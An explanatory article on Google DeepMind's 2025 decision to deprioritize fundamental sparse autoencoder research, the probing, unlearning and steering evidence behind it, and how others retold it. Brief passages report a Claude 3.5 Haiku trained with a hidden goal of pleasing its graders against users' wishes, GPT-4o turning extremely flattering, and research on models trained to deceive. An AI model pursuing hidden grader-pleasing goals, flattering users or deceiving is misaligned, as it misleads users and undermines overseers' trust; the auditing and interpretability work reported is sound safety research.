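SAEs did better when researchers used them to inspect data. While preparing the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues found that a latent for question marks was among those that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca. Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. The datasets also differed in formatting details such as closing brackets. The team normalized the formatting before training any of the probes it reported, and doubted that it would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone.

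Anthropic's team similarly found that one latent with a strong influence on its bioweapons classifier responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings. The classifier treated these instructions as a sign of harmlessness because they were correlated with harmless prompts in the synthetic training data. When the researchers removed the latent and retrained the classifier, it did worse on several synthetic datasets that had the same correlation, but no worse on the "human" dataset.

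Kantamneni and colleagues found two more faults this way. In a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, a punctuation latent was a good detector because the AI text more often ended in a period and the human text in a space. In CoLA, a widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent's classifications repeatedly differed from the labels, and those sentences often did look ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote as correct. By that standard, a quarter of the labels were wrong.

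They also found that logistic regression could uncover the same problems in the datasets. The classifier flagged many of the same mislabeled sentences, and when they ran the AI-text classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was most active on punctuation, which revealed the coincidence. SAEs were more convenient because websites such as Neuronpedia already describe their latents. SAEs could also separate several patterns in a dataset, whereas a single classifier is likely to reveal only the strongest.

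The SAE was clearly better in one test on CoLA, in which the researchers trained classifiers on the faulty labels and tested them on the mislabeled examples. The single latent beat a probe using 128 latents, which beat logistic regression by a considerable margin. The latent had an advantage because the SAE had learned it without labels, so the errors didn't affect it. The SAE gave no gain when the researchers flipped labels at random. One possible explanation for the difference is that random errors tend to cancel out, while consistent errors like CoLA's can lead a probe to learn the wrong rule.

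### Unlearning and steering

Two other groups had tested whether SAEs could change what a model does. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, using a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. A model would get about a quarter of these questions right by guessing, so they kept only those it answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. For Gemma 2B, the older of their two models, this left 172 questions.

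The researchers looked for latents that were often active on hazardous biology text and rarely on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these latents had a non-zero strength *f*, they replaced *f* with a fixed negative number, which pushes the activation away from the latent's direction. Setting *f* to zero had no noticeable effect. In one example, the latent responded to text about evolution and natural selection, and the question was about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. When they set the latent's strength to around −20, the model gave a particular wrong answer with the same confidence, and its predictions on ordinary text hardly changed.

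Removing many topics at once was harder. On Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues compared their method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains some of the model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on other text. The two methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to the model's answers in unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but it seemed to do less harm to the model's general ability to predict text. They concluded that SAE training or their way of intervening would have to change a great deal for the approach to succeed.

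RMU had problems too. After RMU, Gemma 2B answered "A" to 62 percent of the questions, up from 25 percent, which suggests that some of the apparent forgetting was damage. The SAE method left the knowledge in the model's weights, so it could help only if users had no access to the weights. The researchers also tried pushing the activations in a random direction whenever the biology latents were active. This worked much less well than using the latents' own directions on Gemma 2 2B, but about as well on the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the SAE may have done little more than detect that the topic was biology.

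A different recipe gave better results, so it is uncertain how much of this was due to SAEs in general. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), which appeared in the same month as the Google DeepMind post, tested Gemma 2 2B on the same type of biology questions. RMU cut the model's accuracy from 58.6 to 31.5 percent without any loss of general knowledge. The two SAE methods cut it further, to 29.9 and 27.2 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but the model lost some general knowledge. On a score that rewards both forgetting and retention, the methods roughly tied, with 0.807 for RMU and 0.796 and 0.823 for the SAE methods.

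*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 500 concepts for two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts come from descriptions that an automatic pipeline wrote for Gemma Scope latents, so each concept has an SAE latent that is supposed to represent it. A language model wrote examples of each concept for methods other than SAEs to learn from. The benchmark tests how well each method detects a concept in text and how well it steers the model to bring the concept into its answers.

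In the second test, another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero on any of them gives zero, so a method can't succeed by making the model repeat the concept endlessly. Averaged over models and layers, some of the results were:

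| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model, or adding an instruction to the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means (average activation with the concept minus average without) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, using the latent whose description named the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using the latent that best fit the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
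| Classifier based on counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The two SAE rows differ in how the latent was chosen for detection. Choosing it by its description left the SAE far behind, while choosing it with the help of labeled examples recovered most of the difference. This suggests that many of the descriptions were wrong or too shallow and that the dictionaries held better latents for those concepts. Wu and colleagues made the same point, noting that the automatic descriptions lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas. But even the better latents only matched a classifier that counts words and doesn't look inside the model.

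Labeled examples did not help SAEs with steering, but SAEs still beat the linear probe at it, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept can be poor for producing it. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best by a wide margin. More than a year later, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) got SAEs close to one of the fine-tuning baselines on this benchmark by choosing and labeling latents with supervision, which is consistent with the descriptions having been part of the problem.

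### Defects in the dictionaries

Researchers had also been examining SAEs directly and finding faults, and one early worry was about labels. People usually name a latent after the text that activates it most strongly. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. A critic argued in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* that most of the time when this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The critic estimated that the name fits only the strongest activations, which make up less than 10 percent of the total. The critic judged this by eye from a graph, but Smith and colleagues' list of SAE flaws also includes weak activations that don't seem interpretable.

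The sparsity penalty causes a second defect, called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for animals and another for dogs. Both should be active on the word "dog", which adds 2λ to the penalty. If training adds the animal direction to the dog latent, that latent can represent both features, and the penalty falls by λ with no loss of accuracy. The animal latent then stays inactive on dogs. Its label still seems right to anyone who checks only examples where it is active, but a detector that relies on it will miss dogs. A new design, the Matryoshka SAE, had made substantial progress on absorption by the time of Google DeepMind's post.

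Absorption is one way a latent can have low sensitivity, meaning that it often fails to respond to text that fits its description. In the exchange under the post, Neel Nanda listed low sensitivity, missing concepts and composition among the problems that had changed his mind. In composition, one latent represents a combination of concepts that should be separate.

Some latents are active on a large share of all tokens, often without any apparent meaning. Smith and colleagues traced this to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the average number of active latents per token, so very different dictionaries can receive the same penalty. For example, a dictionary of a hundred latents averages about one active latent per token if each is active on 1 percent of tokens, or if one is active on half of all tokens and the other ninety-nine on about 0.5 percent each. The team added a term that grows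 with the square of each latent's frequency, which eliminated most of the very frequent latents with only a small loss of accuracy. They were not sure this was an improvement, because the frequent latents might have represented something real, or the new penalty might have split them into several rarer latents that were just as hard to interpret.

These latents also distort the usual measure of quality, in which a language model writes a description of each latent and researchers score how well the description predicts the latent's activity. Most people then average the scores over all latents. Smith and colleagues described an extreme case in which nearly every latent responds to a single pair of tokens and the few remaining latents do all the reconstruction. Such an SAE would get an excellent average score but explain almost nothing about the model. They recommended weighting each latent's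 score by how often the latent is active.

### How much the experiment could show

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the OOD data in the harmful-intent test, so even the best possible SAE could do little better than tie it. The SAEs' failure to beat the probe is therefore uninformative, but the size of the shortfall is evidence against them. Nanda wrote that he would have been happy with an SAE that was close but slightly worse, and that the size of the gap implied a failure to find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues cautioned against extrapolating to all OOD settings.

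The comparison also favored the linear probe, because the team had used SAEs to find the question marks and stray brackets, and every probe then trained on the cleaned data. Without the cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have relied on those coincidences and done worse on the OOD set, so someone without an SAE might not have ended up with a probe that scored 0.999. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs, but they thought that with more time they could have found the coincidences without one, as Kantamneni and colleagues had on their datasets.

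A more basic difficulty is that even a perfect SAE might have lost to the linear probe. A reader objected under the post that an SAE's latents come from the same activations the linear probe reads, minus whatever the SAE discards. Given clean labels, a linear probe can use whatever direction fits them best, while the SAE probe is limited to a few directions chosen for another purpose. The reader also pointed out that the model's own concept might differ a little from the one in the labels, in which case an SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would score worse. To avoid this problem, the reader suggested predicting what the model will do, for example whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

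Smith and colleagues had come to similar doubts. They had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger or violence, each with its own latent. Looking back, they offered several explanations for the failure:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts at all, in which case a perfect SAE would fail too.
- The concepts may be simple, but the SAE's latents capture them imprecisely.
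- The dictionary may lack some of the directions that matter.
- The dictionary may represent misleading coincidences just as well as the real signal, so restricting a probe to a few latents offers no protection.

Better SAEs could fix the second and third problems but not the first. Removing misleading latents by hand might fix the fourth, but the team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data. They guessed that several of these problems contributed. The drop in performance when probing the SAE's approximations is fairly direct evidence that missing information played some part, since it does not depend on how the latents were chosen. It cannot resolve all of the uncertainty about what a perfect SAE would do.

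Marks separately argued that the experiment tested whether detectors generalize better if they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which was not the claim people cared about. He thought an SAE could decompose activations perfectly and still not help detectors generalize. In his view, a fairer test would let a person read the latents' descriptions and remove irrelevant latents from a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something like this on three tasks, with a language model ranking the latents. It raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the SAE probes had lost from the shift.

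Smith and colleagues put more weight on the pattern across studies than on their own result, but those studies were not fully independent. Arthur Conmy ran parts of the harmful-intent experiment and co-authored the unlearning paper, and two researchers worked on both the Google DeepMind post and the study of 113 datasets. More importantly, all four projects relied mainly on Gemma models and the Gemma Scope SAEs, so a weakness particular to those SAEs would have shown up in all of them. The exceptions were the repetition on Llama 3.1 8B and some SAEs that Farrell and colleagues trained themselves, and neither changed the overall finding.

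In each task, the researchers also knew in advance which concept they wanted and had data to define it, the conditions under which supervised methods are strongest. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and others in which such data were scarce. The goal was to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact search patterns used in programming), and switching off SAE latents worked better than the baselines. Smith and colleagues considered this example somewhat contrived, because a regular expression is a simple concept that is probably easy for an SAE to capture.

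## What Google DeepMind wrote in March 2025, and how it was retold

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its decision about SAEs on March 26, 2025, in a post that eight people signed. Seven weeks later, two critics told newsletter readers that the company was deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability as a whole, which was much broader than what the team had announced.

### The statement in five parts

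In one sentence of the post's summary, Smith and colleagues said they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", would explore other directions, and would keep SAEs in their toolkit. They didn't define "fundamental", but elsewhere they described the same change as being less excited about research on "understanding and improving SAEs". On that reading, the decision covers designing a new kind of SAE but not using an existing one to find faults in a dataset, as the team had just done. The team didn't say how many people or how much time it would move to other work.

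Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, replied on X that he was a bit confused by the word, perhaps because people disagree about what fundamental SAE research is. He preferred to talk about "interpreter models" because he cared about the goal, not the details of the method.

The team cited its own probing results, which it called disheartening but not enough to justify a pivot on their own. It also cited other groups' studies of probing, unlearning and steering, the defects of SAE dictionaries, and a shortage of successes. It relied heavily on the shortage. Smith and colleagues conceded that no single failure meant much, because nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs best. But they reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a convincing case where SAEs beat a simpler method. The strength of that argument depends on how hard people had looked,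 and by early 2025 few had compared SAEs with simpler methods at all. The team did mention some encouraging results, such as making image generators forget concepts and auditing models.

The team deprioritized only its own work on SAEs, "for the moment" and "at least for the short term", without naming a date. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were not committing to giving up on SAEs, and denied that SAEs are useless or that no one should work on them.

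Smith and colleagues' forecast went much further than their decision. They expected that neither SAEs nor related techniques would be a game changer any time soon, and thought it plausible that they never would be. These techniques included transcoders, which learn to imitate part of a model's computation with sparse latents, and crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary for several models or layers. They also guessed that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not say what the right level would be. In their view, the large investment had made most sense when people could hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability, which now seemed less likely. A reader who remembers only the forecast will take away a much stronger message than the decision itself.

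The team also advised people who continued working on SAEs to compete less over slightly better reconstruction at a given sparsity and to work more on the defects that limit SAEs in practice. It suggested taking one known defect, working out why it happens, changing the training to fix it, and checking for improvement. The team was also interested in SAEs that need less compute, even if they are worse. Lower quality defeats the purpose if an SAE is supposed to list a model's true concepts, but it may be acceptable in a practical tool.

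The reason for the group's own choice is the thinnest part. The team named three new directions in a single sentence:

- model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find out what changed
- interpreting models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive
- interpreting "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer

All of this is interpretability research, and the team wrote that understanding the concepts in a model's activations was still a crucial problem. But in its section on strategy, the team didn't compare what these directions might yield with what more SAE research might, or explain whether a team inside an AI company has an advantage in them. The long comparison between SAEs and linear probes doesn't make up for this, because it covers two tools and provides little evidence about the value of three new research programs.

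Smith and colleagues said they could imagine returning to the work if they found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on the core problems of SAEs. Outsiders can't check whether the team has found such a direction, and the team didn't say how much progress would be enough. The team had written that even if SAEs failed its test, the test would be useful for measuring later SAEs, as the unlearning experiments of Farrell and colleagues already had been. It could therefore have set a more specific condition and promised to look again once an SAE probe came close to the linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. It may not have made that promise because, as it admitted, it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

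### What the evidence counted against

Marks copied the ensuing argument from X into the LessWrong comments. In it, Nanda said that besides the probing experiment, he had changed his mind because of other failed tasks, defects that had started to surface, and successes that were mostly niche, contrived or confined to discovery. He found it awkward to convey an overall judgment alongside one piece of the research behind it, especially a piece that was more emotionally salient than the rest. He also said that his team disagreed about how much the probing result should count. The post's strategy section, which uses "we" throughout, doesn't mention that disagreement.

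Marks thought much of this evidence was reasonable but that Nanda had drawn too narrow a lesson from some of it. Marks argued that defects such as poor reconstruction should lower confidence in SAEs specifically. But when a simple method from outside interpretability beats an SAE, the task did not need interpretability, and every interpretability technique becomes less appealing. Marks counted linear probes as outside methods when researchers use them only to classify and don't study the direction they find.

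One of Marks's examples counted against his own work. He had helped run an auditing game in which teams tried to discover a goal that researchers had hidden in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had learned to do whatever it believed its automated graders liked, even when users did not want it. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), two teams with SAEs quickly found the hidden goal. A third found it without SAE latents, using the training data and unrestricted sampling, and a fourth, which had only ordinary customer access, failed. This was one of the better arguments for SAEs. But semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, also proved to be a good baseline. Marks took this almost entirely as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realized.

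Arthur Conmy, one of the eight who signed the announcement, agreed with most of what Marks wrote. The evidence had made him less optimistic about interpretability in general, a broader conclusion than the team announced. Since the first experiments he had done little mechanistic interpretability, working instead on model internals and evaluations. He still thought that SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them.

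Nanda answered that if researchers justify SAEs on practical grounds, SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He agreed that the choice of tasks could have been much better and asked for suggestions. Marks suggested overseeing a model's thinking when no data can isolate the part that matters. He put only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value in discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest in this kind of oversight. For example, a model could report either what it thinks is true or what the human thinks is true. Both give the same answer whenever the human is right, so ordinary labeled examples cannot distinguish them.

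Marks had tried a simpler version of the problem on a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Gender and profession were correlated in its training data. Once the researchers knew this, they could use SAE latents to remove the classifier's reliance on gender, without labeled data that isolated gender. Marks admitted that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task had been easier than he expected. One reader doubted that the general problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability.

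In another reply, someone apparently on the DeepMind team compared SAEs to clustering algorithms. This person wrote that SAEs can give a useful first impression of a model or dataset but often divide things up in inconvenient ways, and that a supervised method will usually do better once there is a hypothesis to test. Marks agreed, since he had been treating SAEs this way all along. He also granted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's concepts probably had "a big update to make".

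Marks gave readers reasonable grounds for treating the probing result as evidence about interpretability in general. A retelling that said Google DeepMind had decided to leave the field would still be false, because the team had put its actual decision in writing.

### Qualifications lost inside the post

LessWrong's editors curate some posts to bring them to more readers. The editor who chose this one praised it for reporting negative results and a deeper shift in response to them. The editor also said it seemed "pretty well-calibrated about the extent of the update", meaning that its claims were about as strong as its evidence, but would have been excited to curate it even without that.

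Someone who skims the post would miss some of these qualifications. The title mentions only "Deprioritising SAE Research", without "fundamental" or "for the moment". The summary at the top includes both and adds that SAEs will stay in use, but it shortens "somewhat over invested" to "over-invested" and omits the conditions for returning to SAE research and the names of the new directions. Nanda's LessWrong page lists the post as a 29-minute read, so presumably many people saw only the title or the summary.

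One reader who commented on the post had missed a caveat in it. The reader objected that the team's new penalty on very frequent latents was unprincipled and might make SAEs worse, then found that the team had raised much the same doubts in a section called "Conclusions". The reader explained that they must have skipped it because they took it for the conclusion of the whole post. A team member replied that the team thought it better to release the idea than not, but would probably have checked it more thoroughly if it had been continuing with SAE work, which is a small sign that the decision to deprioritize that work had already taken effect.

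### An essay with two openings

The most consequential retelling came from outside the interpretability community. On May 15, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field rests on a flawed assumption and has produced almost nothing. They opened the newsletter edition by reporting that Google DeepMind had announced in March that it was deprioritizing "its work on mechanistic interpretability".

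The essay's first sentence is different on the website of AI Frontiers (2025), the magazine that published it. In that version, "Google DeepMind researchers" are deprioritizing work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), "their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability". Calling SAEs their leading approach is fair, since the team's two main goals a year earlier both concerned SAEs. Neither version has a correction notice, and it is unclear which wording came first.

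The newsletter says Google DeepMind is deprioritizing a field, while the website version says some of its researchers are deprioritizing one method within that field. Further down, both versions call SAEs "the field that DeepMind recently deprioritized", which doesn't match the newsletter's opening.

After its opening, the newsletter reports that a month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. The DeepMind team could have agreed with much of what Amodei wanted while spending less time on improving SAEs, but the newsletter makes it seem as though two leading companies had taken opposite sides on the field.

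Even the website version omits "fundamental" and "for the moment", along with the team's plan to keep using SAEs. The essay accurately reports that DeepMind's SAE research yielded disappointing results and that SAEs underperformed a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, but it includes none of the other evidence the team relied on.

### The essay's own argument

The essay's argument does not depend on the announcement, which is one example among others. Hendrycks and Hiscott start from the idea that modern AI models are complex systems, with countless weak connections whose combined behavior doesn't show up in any one part. Scientists who study such systems usually work at a higher level. Meteorologists predict the weather without following each molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior neuron by neuron. People often cannot explain their own choices either, such as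 why they picked a particular parking space, so Hendrycks and Hiscott see little reason to expect a simple account of a model's reasoning.

They next point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. They suggest that if such an explanation captured everything the model does, nobody would have needed so large a model. A short explanation can still cover the main patterns, but it leaves out the exceptions, which are often where an AI system becomes dangerous.

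They then go through the record of earlier methods:

| Method | Problem according to the essay |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization, which produces images that strongly activate a neuron | Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and images that nobody has hand-picked are often hard to interpret |
| Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter most to a decision | A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values |
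| Reading a neuron from the sentences that activate it most, in the language model BERT | The pattern vanished on a different dataset |
| Tracing the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters | The work took months, and the neurons explained less when the format of the task changed slightly |

SAEs are the fifth case. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should get fewer resources and that people planning for AI safety should assume it will not succeed. They do not ask researchers to stop exploring it altogether.

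As an alternative, they recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behavior. Hendrycks has an interest in this comparison because he writes about using the method himself, but DeepMind's experiment fits the essay's recommendation fairly well. The linear probe that beat DeepMind's SAEs also reads a pattern spread across a whole activation.

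The argument about size shows that no short explanation can be complete, but many safety questions don't need a complete one. Smith and colleagues had written in March that a decent approximation of a model's computation might be enough to understand deception or debug a strange failure. The essay's warning about exceptions is a serious objection. In the DeepMind experiment, a probe trained on the SAE's approximations performed only a little worse on familiar prompts but much worse on unfamiliar ones, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict.

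A reader of the newsletter edition questioned the division between studying parts and studying the whole. The reader had trained SAEs on a small Llama model tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, and 13 of the 15 latents specific to the tuning had almost no effect when removed. Of five groups of latents that were active together, three had between two and seven times the effect of the best single latent. The study was small and informally reported, but it used SAEs, which the essay rejects, to do something close to what the essay recommends.

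In August 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford replied more broadly to this kind of skepticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), without naming the essay or the DeepMind post. He noted that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. He also said the field has had returns. For example, analysis of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others, has repeatedly led to better models. But on safety he conceded most of what Hendrycks and Hiscott claimed. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed by watching its behavior, and as far as is publicly known, nobody used interpretability to diagnose or fix it. Potts wrote that he still had no safety success story to point to.

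He was also wary of dismissing whole areas, because he had seen neural networks and reinforcement learning go from unfashionable to dominant. He worried about steering people away from a topic that later turned out to matter. He recommended judging interpretability "claim by claim", which is also a sensible way to read a deprioritization announcement. A team's finding about one tool on one task may be correct even if its forecast for the tool is too pessimistic, and neither the finding nor the forecast settles whether anyone should study the inside of a model.

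### Forum readers

Forum readers retold the decision more loosely and usually drew a milder conclusion. *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability*, a note in the researcher Jan Betley's shortform (a running feed of brief posts on LessWrong), cites the announcement as a reason to think interpretability is harder than people expect. It says that "GDM decided to deprioritize SAEs", although about a year earlier many people had believed SAEs would make the field easy.

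The wording drops the same qualifiers as the essay, but the inference is close to what the team wrote. Smith and colleagues had said that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet", so it is reasonable to conclude that a hoped-for shortcut had failed. The note adds that pivots are normal, but that there may not be time for many of them before AI becomes very powerful. It describes itself as a rough brain dump by someone without much direct experience of the field.

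Most of its case has nothing to do with SAEs. The main objection is that researchers can show that some latent is active on a particular statement about horses, but for safety they may need a test that works on every statement. Similarly, it is easier to learn that one substance causes cancer than to be able to tell for any substance. A contributor to Google DeepMind's published safety strategy agreed that guarantees seem out of reach, but said this is true of every method because neural networks are too complex. Another commenter compared interpretability with medicine, where doctors use many drugs without knowing how they work, and thought that researchers already knew the field was hard, since Amodei expected it to need five to ten years.

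*SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post about the Hendrycks and Hiscott essay, repeats DeepMind's announcement second-hand. The writer quotes the essay's paragraph on SAEs, including the line about DeepMind, and asks whether "focus should no longer be put into SAEs". The writer describes the essay as an attack on Anthropic's focus on SAEs, but Hendrycks and Hiscott were criticizing the field of mechanistic interpretability, with SAEs as one of five examples. The writer thought that SAEs and representation engineering could both be valuable.

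The first commenter linked to the DeepMind post and gave a more useful answer than either text quoted in the thread. This person wrote that applying SAEs to yet another model or problem without a baseline was less interesting than fixing known defects and testing SAEs against strong baselines. Smith and colleagues had given similar advice, so the thread recovered the post's original scope once someone had consulted it.

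The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* made a different complaint in its review of papers from March 2025. Its writer thought SAEs had always seemed meant as components for tracing circuits, the chains of steps by which a model reaches an answer, and never as replacements for probes, so work comparing the two was not addressing "quite the right question". The passage doesn't name the DeepMind post, but the objection applies to the post's main experiment. It applies less well to the team's overall judgment, which also covered transcoders, the tools Anthropic had just used for circuit tracing. That method, however, worked reliably on only about a quarter of the prompts Anthropic studied.

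### A defender's version

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who publishes as agarriga, wrote that people had started telling him that SAEs don't work, implying that he should work on something else. He called this an overcorrection. SAEs had not helped his own research at all, and he thought that missing the height of the excitement in 2024 had saved him from disappointment.

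Garriga-Alonso described the DeepMind post as the turning point in a decline that had other causes. A group led by Lee Sharkey had given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and turned to breaking down a model's weights. A paper had found that SAEs, together with the usual automatic labeling of latents, seemed to work about as well on models with random weights as on trained ones. Garriga-Alonso suspected that this mostly showed how poor the automatic labeling was, and expected labeling to improve as AI does. He also acknowledged that SAEs still explained only about 80 percent of the variance in activations.

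His disagreement with the DeepMind team is largely about the goal. He wants to understand fully how language models think and believes that finding their concepts is the only way to make progress, so he thinks a weak tool for finding concepts is worth improving until a better one exists. Smith and colleagues doubted that a set of true concepts exists and had adopted a more modest standard, usefulness on tasks. Someone who accepts his goal can therefore agree with every result in the post and keep working on SAEs.

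Yet even this defender overstated the decision, writing that the team was "stopping work on them and starting to work on probes instead". The post says that SAEs will remain a tool, and probes are not among the three new directions it names. The mistake is understandable, because the team had praised linear probes as effective and light on compute and expected them to have many practical uses in monitoring. Nanda has also told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes".

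### The five parts side by side

The table compares the post with four retellings that describe the decision in their own words. These examples can show which parts of the post retellings omit, but not how often this happens.

| Part | Original post | Essay, newsletter edition | Essay, website edition | Betley's shortform | Garriga-Alonso's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Less fundamental SAE research; SAEs stay in use as a tool | Deprioritizing work on mechanistic interpretability (a later paragraph narrows this to SAEs) | Deprioritizing work on SAEs | Deprioritizing SAEs | Stopping work on SAEs and moving to probes |
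| Evidence | The probing test, other groups' studies, defects in dictionaries, few successes | Disappointing results; SAEs lost to a simple baseline | Same as the newsletter | None | The team's disappointment |
| Scope | The team's own effort, for the moment; some SAE work elsewhere still valuable | The company; no time limit | Google DeepMind researchers; no time limit | The company; no time limit | The team; no time limit |
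| Reason for the group's own choice | SAEs unlikely to be a game changer; three other interpretability directions to explore | None | None | None | None beyond disappointment |
| Reopening conditions | An important and tractable direction, or significant progress on core problems | None | None | None | None |

All four retellings leave out the time limit and the conditions for returning to SAEs. Garriga-Alonso, who wanted SAE research to continue, left them out too, which suggests that hostility to the method is not the main cause. The conditions would have helped his case, because the team had already said that better SAEs could bring it back. "DeepMind deprioritized SAEs" is short and roughly true, and a writer who needs one sentence of background has little reason to look for conditions that are missing from both the title and the summary.

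The newsletter makes a different kind of mistake, because it is wrong about what Google DeepMind was deprioritizing. Readers who think it was SAEs will be wrong about how much and for how long, but readers who think it was mechanistic interpretability will also expect the team to have stopped publishing in the field, and may discount its later interpretability work or fail to look for it.

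## How much one team's announcement should change other people's plans

After reading Google DeepMind's post and its qualifications, a doctoral student halfway through a project on SAEs and a funder considering a proposal for one still have to decide how much to change their own plans because this team will do less. Economists and philosophers of science have built simple models of such decisions. The calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning, not to estimate what SAEs are worth.

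### Dividing researchers between directions

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two directions to work on. A direction with *n* people produces *a*√*n* of value, where *a* measures how promising it is. The square root represents diminishing returns because the easy discoveries come first, and producing twice as much takes four times as many people.

One more researcher adds about a/(2√n) to a direction that already has n researchers. The best split is where an extra person would add the same amount to either direction, which happens when the number of researchers on each is proportional to *a*². If *a* is 3 for the favored direction and 1 for the alternative, then out of 100 people, 90 should work on the favored direction and 10 on the alternative.

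Suppose new evidence convinces everyone that the favored direction's *a* is only 1, a third of what they had believed. The two directions are now equally promising.

| Response to the news | Split | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 90 and 10 | 12.6 |
| 40 people move | 50 and 50 | 14.1 |
| Everyone leaves the favored direction | 0 and 100 | 10.0 |

The best response is for many people to switch while half the field stays where it was. If everyone abandons the direction, the result is worse than if everyone ignores the news. Even if *a* had fallen to 0.5, half the figure for the alternative, 20 people should have stayed.

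Each departure also makes the next one less worthwhile. Right after the news, a person who moves adds about 0.16 to the alternative and takes only 0.05 from the old direction. Once 40 people have moved, both figures are 0.07, so there is no gain from more people moving. The evidence behind a team's announcement gives others a reason to leave, but the case for leaving is weaker once the team itself has gone. The people with the best alternatives should go first, and a team inside an AI company probably has better alternatives than most.

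Part of this result follows from the square-root formula, under which the first few people in any direction are always worth having, but it need not hold in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's models. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes imaginary chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build toy models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. Each chemist sensibly chooses crystallography, and they are still working on the problem because only guesswork could have solved it.

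Kitcher gives each method a probability of success of p(1 − e^(−kn)) when *n* people use it. Here *p* is the best chance the method could ever have, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. With *N* people in total, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 100 chemists, a *k* of 0.05, and ceilings of 60 percent for crystallography and 20 percent for guesswork, the formula puts 61 chemists on crystallography and 39 on guesswork, even though everyone considers guesswork only a third as promising. The chance that somebody finds the structure is then 74 percent, compared with 60 percent if all 100 use crystallography. With only 20 chemists, all of them should use crystallography, because even the twentieth improves the odds more that way than by guessing. A small field like alignment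 therefore has less reason than a large one to spread its researchers across methods.

Some methods also produce little until enough people use them. Kitcher considered this case too, and found that if the whole field could not exhaust the potential of even the better method, everyone should work on that method. The cost of training SAEs may have created such a threshold for SAE research. Google DeepMind had lowered it by releasing the trained SAEs in Gemma Scope, so a small group could continue with existing SAEs more easily than it could have started from nothing.

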